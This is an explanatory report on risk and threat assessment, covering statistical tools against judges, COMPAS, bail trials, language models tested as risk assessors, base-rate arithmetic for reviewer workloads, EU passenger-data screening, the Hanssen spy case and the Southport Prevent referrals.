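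*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

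A formula's main advantage is probably its consistency, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found evidence of this in bail decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg's team trained one model to predict judges' decisions, and following that model would have reduced crime more than following the judges. The model had learned the judges' general policy without their day-to-day variation.

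Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. A threat assessor might similarly learn that a low-scoring man has bought a rifle and asked where his former wife now works. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

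This research applies only partly to threat assessment. Fitting a formula requires many past cases with known outcomes. Courts have these for bail, but no school system has had enough attackers to fit a reliable formula for school attacks. In addition, most of the experts in the older studies relied on unaided judgement, so the results are weaker evidence against structured professional judgement.

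### COMPAS and the crowd

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. The study used 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose records over the next two years were known. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend. Participants were right 62% of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

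The participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, feedback that officials rarely get. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got almost the same result. They then withheld the feedback, tried other sets of offenders and gave some participants more information about each case. Algorithms were more accurate than people on the three other datasets, especially when people got no feedback. They were also more accurate when both had more risk factors to use.

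People without feedback predicted violent reoffending correctly about 60% of the time, and COMPAS almost 90%. That gap exaggerates the tool's skill, because few of the defendants committed a violent offence and never predicting one would also have scored very well. Much of what participants learned from feedback was how rare violence is. Real assessors need to learn this too, but judges who detain harmless people never get that feedback.

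The two experiments show that 65% accuracy is unimpressive for a commercial product, but not that lay people or COMPAS could replace judges. Across many validation studies, tools of this kind do better than chance, but not by much. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

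COMPAS is also the subject of a long dispute about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk but only 23% of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for either group. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, a tool might flag 60% of the future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group might reoffend. If 500 of 1,000 people in the first group will reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40%. If 200 of 1,000 in the second group will reoffend, it wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. A human assessor with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value would produce the same disparity.

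### Algorithms against real judges

Kleinberg and colleagues studied real bail decisions in New York, where judges had to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and used the differences between lenient and strict judges to deal with selective labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulations suggested following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Most of the crime counted here was failure to appear. The judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released dangerous people who had been arrested for something minor.

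Ben-Michael and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool there was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risks of missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A local rule turns these ratings into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signed promise or to require cash bail, money the defendant must deposit to be released. If the court had always followed the recommendations, it would have required bail unnecessarily from more people than the judge did. Its overall error rate for violent crime would also have been higher than the judge's.

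These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different tools. One is a model trained on a large body of local cases, and the other is a nine-factor points system designed for use across the country. Whether algorithms are better than judges therefore depends on the algorithm. The New York figures also come from a simulation, and no court has let the model make its bail decisions to test whether the gains are real.

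The Dane County finding also depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a missed offence. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times worse than an unnecessary bail demand would use a ratio of 0.1, and at that ratio the data do not show that either was better.

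### What judges do with a score

Most courts choose between a judge alone and a judge with a risk score. Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to high-scoring offenders and shorter ones to low-scoring offenders, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac also report in their working paper that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

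Judges' departures from Virginia's recommendations varied systematically with factors such as the offender's age and employment. Some of these departures may not have been errors. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may believe that he will probably reoffend but is less to blame than an older man. But black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations suggested, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that explains this.

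The Virginia study compared sentences before and after a reform, so other changes could have affected the result. Dane County ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019. Staff gave the judge the PSA printout if the last digit of the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data and found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the score was available.

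The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the score influenced decisions. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the judge had the printout, against 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants in the group with scores and 27% in the group without went on to new criminal activity before their cases ended, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of days spent in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not change either.

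Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, and bail seems to have deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail. The other 95% would have behaved the same whatever the judge decided, so even a perfect forecast could have prevented little. If this is right, the trial is weaker evidence against scores than it seems, because judges were using the score to make a decision that rarely changed what defendants did.

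A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much the results depend on the court. Judges there made the first bail decision from the papers, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The agreement rates below follow from the two research teams' published figures.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
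| Judge agreed with the recommendation after seeing it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Who was harsher in most disagreements | The PSA | The judge |

In both places the recommendation changed about 6% of decisions. The PSA made the judge in Dane County stricter with some defendants, and it made Utah's judges more lenient. The table also supports the earlier point about Durham's police, that frequent agreement does not prove deference, because the Dane County judge's decisions matched the recommendation seven times in ten even when the judge had not read it.

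The Utah score seems to contain information that judges did not use. Among defendants released by judges who had not seen the score, police rearrested 9.8% of those who would have been released under it and 17.4% of those who would not. Both groups were free, so selective labels do not explain the gap, but the comparison covers only people whom judges were willing to release.

Imai and colleagues argue that courts need a "triage score" that takes into account how a person is likely to behave under each available decision. A conventional score estimates what the person will do if nobody intervenes, and officials treat a high number as a reason to act. But some high-risk people will offend whatever the court does, and bail may make matters worse for others, perhaps because they lose a job. A triage score suits threat assessment well, since the aim there is to change what someone does next,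 but it is much harder to estimate because nobody ever sees the same person under two decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this research and conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also see no sign that judges rely too much on scores, and think this should reduce concern about automation bias.

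That reassurance goes a little too far, because judges who often disagree with a score may still accept it in the cases where it is wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured how often the judge correctly overrode the PSA and found no clear improvement from showing it. Judges are also unusual reviewers because they have high status, long experience of making the same decision without software, and a file of their own to read. A content moderator with 20 seconds for each case has none of these, so the courts' experience may not apply to content moderation.

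Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. Both these judges and those who did worse had facts that the algorithm lacked, but the better judges picked out the useful ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

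### When a pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An agency whose staff now work without software could cite the first result to justify buying it, and a supplier could cite the second to argue for removing the staff.

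The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. Classifying a person as a threat is a task of this kind. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

The losses occur when reviewers override more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a program is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides it in 100. If she picks those cases at random, about 80 of her overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one and 20 will do the reverse, so accuracy will fall from 80% to 74%. She improves on the program only if more than half of her overrides are correct, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. She can do this even if she is less accurate than the program overall,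 as long as she can tell which of its answers are probably wrong.

This is easier if she has information the program lacks. A psychologist who has spoken to the boy can correct a program given only his messages, whereas a second person reading the same messages may just add noise. The average from the meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that any human check will improve accuracy, but it should not discourage anyone whose reviewers have extra information.

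### Language models as threat assessors

The tools described so far use a short list of recorded facts. A language model can read the interview notes, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps. Few have compared the model's answers with what the people assessed went on to do.

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate the risk of rearrest. They compared the estimates with those of a conventional statistical model trained on 4,000 cases, with 91 administrative facts about each. GPT-5 outperformed the statistical model without any special training on arrest outcomes. This suggests that the transcripts contain useful information that the administrative record lacks. It does not show that GPT-5 reasons better from the same facts, because the two models had different information.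 The sample is also small, and rearrest can be observed only for prisoners who have been released.

GPT-5's explanations did not reliably account for its predictions. This is a serious problem for a parole board, because its members would naturally judge a prediction by the reasons given for it. A plausible paragraph about a prisoner's remorse may have little to do with why the model rated him low risk.

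Ben-Michael and colleagues also used real outcomes to test Llama 3, an open-source model, on the Dane County cases. It set bail for many more harmless people than the judge did. But they gave it only the facts behind the PSA score and not the police officer's account, so they didn't test whether its ability to read would help. Llama 3 is also several generations old, so its poor performance is weak evidence about current models.

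Other tests measure whether a model agrees with experts. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) had two trained assessors and ChatGPT-4o each rate the same anonymised case using the TRAP-18, a structured list of 18 warning signs for terrorist violence by people acting alone. The assessors took two and a half to three hours and the model took under two minutes. All three agreed on the eight signs of recent behaviour, such as fixation on a cause and direct threats.

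They agreed much less on the ten background characteristics. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.58 between the two humans, 0.62 between the model and one of them, and 0.23 between the model and the other. When the researchers reworded only the item about group membership, to remove a confusing negative, the model also changed its answers on two other items, including "history of criminal violence", which it changed from absent to present.

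This was one case, nobody compared the ratings with a later outcome, and the owner of the TRAP-18 co-wrote the paper. The time saved is the most convincing result, but someone still has to check the ratings against the file, and a careful check would use up some of that time.

Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared several AI models with human experts on the HCR-20, a structured tool for assessing the risk of violence. The models gave higher risk scores and agreed with one another more than the experts did. They concentrated on past offences, while the experts gave more weight to recent improvement. Farber invented the cases, so there were no real outcomes to check the scores against. The models may also have agreed only because they learned from similar text and share the same mistakes.

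*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. It treats the human decision as the standard, so a better decision by a model would count as an error. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had to identify the type and severity of risk in accounts based on what participants said about their own past, 50 of them involving domestic violence. Recognising danger in a description of past violence is useful for a helpline, but it is easier than judging from an ambiguous message whether violence is coming.

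## Working out how many alarms reviewers will face

Anyone who asks staff to review a program's flags needs to know roughly how many flags will arrive and what share of them will be right. Both depend on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Among the 1,000 psychiatric patients in the earlier example, one in ten became violent and half of the flags were right. When security services screen a whole population, real threats are much rarer, so even very accurate software is wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

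### From error rates to flags

Suppose a program screens N people. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Of the b × N real threats, the program flags s × b × N. Of the (1 − b) × N harmless people, it flags f × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the real threats flagged by everyone flagged gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

Positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

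This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A flag changes the probability that a person is a threat from b, its value before screening, to the positive predictive value.

In a population of ten million that includes 100 real threats, a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the threats. It would also flag about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 people, so only 90 of about 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, would be right. A flag is strong evidence, since it makes a person about 900 times as likely to be a threat as before, but the starting probability was one in 100,000.

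Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to 1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to about 8%. Screening fewer people can help even more. If the program examined only 100,000 people whom somebody had already reported, and 50 of the threats were among them, it would flag 45 threats and about 100 harmless people, so 31% of its flags would be correct. However, it could not find the other 50 threats, because it would not examine them.

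In practice nobody knows that there are 100 threats. If there are only 10, the program produces about 10,010 flags, and if there are 1,000 it produces about 10,900. An agency can therefore plan its staffing without knowing the base rate, because almost all of the flags are for harmless people. But the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value) would be 0.1% with 10 threats and 8% with 1,000, so a supplier who promises a particular value is also guessing how common threats are.

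### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads every flag and confirms 80% of the flags on real threats and 5% of those on harmless people. The table compares her with an equally skilled colleague who confirms 95% of the flags without reading them.

| | Real threats | Harmless people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the reviewer who reads everything | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |
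| Kept by the reviewer who reads 5% | 89 | 9,525 | 0.9% |

A flag that the careful reviewer upholds is about 14 times as likely to be right as an unreviewed one. But she also discards 18 real threats, and the software had already missed 10, so 28 of the 100 get through. Her colleague barely improves the odds that a flag is right, although the agency can truthfully report that a person approved every case. He discards only one real threat, so a manager who counted only misses would rate him the better reviewer. An agency has to test its reviewers to find out which kind it has, for instance by planting cases whose answers it already knows.

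The careful reviewer's 5% may be optimistic. The software flagged the harmless people she reviews because something about them looked suspicious, so they are harder to clear than a random sample. If she kept 20% of them, 2,000 would remain and fewer than 4% of her approvals would be right.

At 20 minutes each, 10,090 flags take about 3,360 hours to read. That is slightly less than a year's work for two people, at 1,800 hours each. If the same number arrived every day, the agency would need about 480 reviewers working seven hours a day. The reviewer who reads only 5% of the flags needs 168 hours for the year's batch, so an agency short of staff might tolerate him.

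The saving disappears at the next stage, when investigators take up the cases the reviewer approves. If each case takes them 14 hours, the careful reviewer's 572 cases take about 8,000 hours, while her colleague's 9,614 take about 135,000, a year's work for 75 people. An agency with fewer than 75 investigators will have to skim those cases too, or act on them without investigating.

### When a flag justifies action

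Someone must then decide whether a 12.6% chance of being right is enough to act on. Let p be the probability that a person is a threat. If officials act, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If they do nothing, it is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which is when p is above this threshold:

p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

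The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm, and the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1%.

Each possible action has its own threshold, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads to reading a file and a lot of harm if it leads to an arrest. A 0.9% chance can easily justify 20 minutes' reading. The probability should also be specific to the individual. The 12.6% figure is an average over 572 people, and a good investigator will soon find that some of them are much more worrying than others.

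It is hard to decide how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful detention. Suppose officials know nothing more about the 572 people and consider detaining them all. The formula supports this for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful detention, even though 500 harmless people would lose their liberty. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a miss, as his ratio suggests, the threshold for detention is 91%, whereas the reverse ratio gives 9%. Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes, and a bomber left at large may kill dozens of people, so his ratio is a poor guide to prevention, though arithmetic can't provide a better one. Some people also refuse to weigh the two harms at all, because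 they think an innocent person has a right not to be detained, however large the benefit to others.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. A miss does only as much harm as intervention would have prevented. If intervention works half the time, the harm assigned to a miss in the formula should be halved, which raises a threshold of 1% to about 2%. This matters in places like Dane County, where bail seems to have changed few defendants' behaviour. False alarms can also do hidden harm, since people who see a harmless friend questioned may stop reporting their worries.

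The people who set the threshold also rarely suffer the consequences of both missed threats and false alarms. An official may fear the inquiry after an attack much more than a complaint from a traveller who missed a flight. A company has its own interests to weigh too, as OpenAI does when deciding whether to report a user to the police.

### How the EU screens air passengers

The European Union uses software followed by human review on a large scale. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger name records to a passenger information unit in each member country. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a record may include a traveller's itinerary, contact details, payment method, seat and baggage. Airlines collect these details to manage bookings, and nobody has verified them.

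The unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also compare them with preset criteria for suspicious travel patterns. If it finds a match, a staff member must review the case before the unit can pass it to an authority such as the police or customs, which then decides what to do.

The software picked out 0.59% of passengers for further examination in 2019, according to the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, notes that individual review found at least five out of six of the people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches.

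The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) give later figures for Germany. Both contain the federal government's answers to members of parliament. The percentages below are calculated from these figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers repeatedly | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
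| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases rejected | 58% | 59% |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The software produced about one case for every 700 passengers, close to the rate in the worked example, and staff reviewed every case. At 20 minutes each, the 247,042 cases from 2025 would require about 46 full-time reviewers. The unit had 100 posts in June 2026. It has other work, including thousands of requests to search old records, but it appears to have enough people to review each case properly. Unlike the careless reviewer, its staff clearly do not approve nearly every case.

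The two figures do not show that matching has improved since 2019, because the earlier one counts people across the whole EU, while the German one counts cases in a single country. A rejection also shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the software, and nobody knows how many dangerous passengers matched nothing.

The German reviewers' task is also easier than most threat assessment. More than 98% of the cases in 2025 came from databases, so reviewers mainly had to check whether the passenger or document was really the one in the alert. About three-quarters of the forwarded cases were about objects, and the German government has no count of their outcomes. For alerts about people, officers found the right passenger and took action 12,819 times, most often with a targeted check. The 1,556 people arrested were already wanted for arrest, so the arrests are evidence that the system can find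 a known name on a passenger list.

Pattern matching is closer to threat assessment because it can pick out people the police have never heard of. In October 2025 Germany was using 83 patterns, most of them for the federal police. The published figures do not give separate rejection rates for patterns and databases. There were so few pattern cases that the overall rate would differ by less than two percentage points whether reviewers rejected all of them or none.

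### What the Court required of the review

The case began when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The Court held that, because the software makes so many errors, the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

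Staff must therefore review each match individually, whether it comes from a database or from a pattern. They may pass a case on only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism or serious crime. They must hold it back if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. The unit must give them clear, objective criteria, so that two reviewers treat similar passengers alike, and document the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police or customs should prefer the reviewer's judgment where appropriate.

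The Court of Justice of the European Union also required that travellers be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. A judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review, because nobody might be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review pointless. The same concern applies to a fixed model whose workings nobody can follow, although the ban on self-learning systems does not expressly cover it.

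These rules would forbid approving 95% of cases unread, but they set no minimum time for a review. They also limit how many people are screened. A country may apply the system to all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must select routes or airports for which it has specific indications. Screening fewer people can reduce the number of false alarms that reach reviewers. Yet by the end of 2025 Germany was processing every route into the country from elsewhere in the EU, as well as 235 outgoing ones. Agreements to share data with Iceland and Switzerland have also come into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland*.

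The Court did not say how many false alarms would make a system disproportionate, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. According to a summary in the criminal law journal eucrim, the Commission's 2020 review concluded that the system did not impinge on honest travellers, citing the small fraction of passengers whose data reached the police. That reasoning treats a flag as harmless if a reviewer discards it. The Court did count such a flag as an intrusion, because an official has looked closely at the person's data, but it judged the intrusion acceptable with the safeguards. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), by the digital rights network EDRi, called it regrettable that the directive had survived.

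## Guarding against a compromised or biased assessor

The calculations so far assume that assessors' mistakes are honest. A compromised assessor serves the threat or some other hidden interest. Suppose a smuggler pays a border officer to clear him, and she judges the other 999 people on her list correctly. She is right 99.9% of the time. Her managers could test her with cases whose answers they already know and still not catch her, because she is dishonest only about the smuggler.

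A loyal assessor can still be biased and repeatedly make the same mistake about the same kind of person. Software can also be compromised or biased, so an agency can't escape either problem by choosing between people and software. It can add a second assessor likely to fail on different cases, but this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Robert Hanssen and the search for a mole

Robert Hanssen was an agent of the FBI, which leads the search for foreign spies inside the United States. He spied for the Soviet Union and later Russia, with long breaks, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and contributed to the execution of at least three of them. The fullest public account of how he escaped notice is the summary of *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003),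 by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

According to the Inspector General's summary, Hanssen was a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit at FBI headquarters from 1987, where he could read about the bureau's most sensitive sources and operations. He was not in charge of finding the mole, as popular accounts often claim, but he could undermine the search without running it. According to the Webster Commission's *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), he gave the Soviets a comprehensive review of allegations that they had penetrated the FBI. He stopped spying in December 1991 and said he did so out of guilt. The Inspector General doubts this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new joint search. In spring 1999 he found the investigation that was looking for him on the FBI's computer system, and within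 a day he had the name of the man the bureau wrongly suspected.

That man was a CIA officer. Another CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, had betrayed many of the same sources as Hanssen. After arresting Ames in 1994, the FBI kept looking for a second mole and decided early on that this one also worked at the CIA. Missing records may have protected the FBI's own staff. When the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested its two best sources in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, it could not determine which of its employees had known about them, so it investigated none. A joint team's report in 1993 listed 40 CIA employees with access to the betrayed operations but had no comparable list for the FBI.

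The Inspector General considers the initial choice of the CIA officer as a suspect understandable. But a long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, and the squad in charge still became more convinced of his guilt, partly because of his sometimes odd behaviour and partly because it believed an objective, scientific process had picked him out. If the squad had started 50% sure, and expected a thorough search to find proof against a guilty man four times in five, finding none should have cut its confidence to about 17%. Several senior managers had serious doubts but deferred to the squad. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed no doubt. The FBI investigated none of its own employees in this search until late 2000, when it received information identifying Hanssen. It later exonerated the CIA officer.

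### Controls on human assessors

Before Hanssen's arrest, the FBI's internal security depended on trust. In 25 years the bureau never asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once. Common controls against disloyal staff would have helped, some more than others.

Separation of duties means that nobody checks their own work or controls the record of it. Hanssen ran thousands of improper searches on the FBI's computer system, including searches for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could log these searches, but the FBI reviewed the log only after somebody had made an allegation. The Webster Commission concluded that an auditing programme would surely have flagged him. Two years after his arrest, the FBI still left these audits to the agents who ran each case. The Inspector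 General wanted immediate warnings of unauthorised access and a check for employees who look themselves up.

A two-person rule is useful when one person's decision can end an inquiry, though it would not have stopped Hanssen from reading files, since he could do that alone. In 1992 Hanssen took charge of a unit that approved proposed investigations, and field offices complained that he rejected far too many. The Inspector General treats this as poor management, which it probably was. But a compromised assessor could reject proposals deliberately, and his superiors could not tell from the rejection rate whether he was compromised or just a poor manager. They would have to have somebody else review a sample of the rejected proposals.

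Rotation moves staff between posts so that an officer and a smuggler, for example, have less time to build a corrupt relationship. It would have been a poor defence against Hanssen. The FBI moved him often, and most moves gave him new secrets to sell. When he joined a team that inspected field offices, he took documents from the offices he visited and passed them to the KGB. An organisation that rotates staff therefore also needs to remove the access that came with their old jobs. Rotation can also leave someone with nobody responsible for supervising them. Hanssen spent six years at the State Department before returning to headquarters, and nobody wrote a performance evaluation of him there.

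Hanssen told the investigators that a meaningful financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than any other measure. He is not a reliable source, but his behaviour supports the claim, because he deposited thousands of dollars of KGB money in an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* recounts that the FBI was already violating a presidential order to collect such disclosures. But a financial check would not reveal someone who spies out of conviction or because of blackmail, and it is useless if nobody follows up on what it finds. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass the information on.

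The case for polygraph tests is weaker. After Ames's arrest, FBI security managers asked for random tests, but their superiors refused, largely out of a reasonable fear of false positives. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. The prospect of a test may still deter some people, but failing one is a very poor reason to end someone's career.

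Outside investigators are the best remedy for an organisation's reluctance to suspect itself, provided they see all the evidence. A CIA team was already working with the FBI, but the FBI did not tell the team about some of its cases, including one of a spy in the FBI's own ranks. The Justice Department was also supposed to act as a check, but the FBI did not tell prosecutors about the setbacks in its investigation. The Inspector General recommended rotating executives from the CIA and other agencies through a senior post in the FBI's counterespionage section, and involving prosecutors as soon as investigators focus on one suspect. It also recommended a permanent unit whose only job is to determine whether there is a spy inside the FBI.

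Such changes take hold slowly. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Inspector General had found only "mixed progress". FBI analyst Leandro Aragoncillo had sent dozens of classified documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines. Colleagues had raised concerns about him, but the bureau began to investigate aggressively only after another agency alerted it.

### The Southport referrals

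On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked eleven children and two adults in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls aged six, seven and nine. Teachers had referred him three times, between December 2019 and April 2021, to Prevent, the UK programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Police officers assess these referrals first and can either close a case or send it to Channel, where the police, the council, health services and schools plan support together. Nobody has suggested that the officers who assessed him were disloyal, but they closed all three referrals without sending any to Channel.

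The boy was 13 at the first referral. His previous school had excluded him over a knife, and he admitted taking one there ten times. His new school had caught him researching American school shootings in class. Within days of the referral, he went back to the old school and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick, again carrying a knife. At a meeting the Prevent officer then attended, the police reported that a relative had described a "hit list" of three people. According to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), the officer's assessment of 23 December recorded that he was capable of violence and intended to harm people, that his behaviour was escalating, and that he had said a terrorist attack, probably the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, was a good thing. It also stated that he had no clear ideology.

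Two officers visited him on 3 January 2020. He told them he had reached the material on shootings through a link in a news article and that he carried weapons because of bullying. They saw no sign of extremist views. Later that month they closed the case because they saw no terrorism or extremism concerns and other agencies were already helping him. The police had still not finished examining his devices, and Prevent had not received his search history.

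The review found that the officers had mostly followed procedure but had made the wrong decision. According to the review, his explanation for the searches was implausible, the closure was premature, and there was already enough information for Channel in December. The lack of an ideology should not have ruled this out, because a letter sent to Prevent staff six months earlier had listed people obsessed with mass violence, including school shootings, among those who might need attention even if they had no particular target group.

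The review also identifies a misunderstanding that could easily occur elsewhere. A police intelligence unit used the phrase "CT/DE relevant" (for counter-terrorism and domestic extremism) when it decided whether to store an item in its database. On 8 January the unit also noted that Prevent could close the case, although that was not the unit's decision. The Prevent officers may therefore have mistaken "not relevant", a decision about storage, for a second opinion that the boy was no terrorist risk.

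The later referrals show how one judgement can shape the next. In February 2021 his old school reported social media posts that worried another pupil, and in April his current school reported that he had been looking up a London bomb. Each time, the officer noted the earlier closures and sought no information beyond the new referral. Prevent had nominally assessed him three times, but the second and third assessments added little to the first.

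The review is limited because its author knew the outcome, worked only from documents and could not interview the officers. *Prevent Learning Review*, by the campaign group Prevent Watch, disputes that the closures were a mistake. But according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*, a public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, also concluded in April 2026 that Prevent should have referred him to Channel on all three occasions. It based this on what the regional counter-terrorism police ought to have known. Fulford criticised a "disturbing lack of clarity" about which agency, if any, was in the lead. A local police team had assumed that Prevent was leading, while Prevent was closing the case because other agencies were involved.

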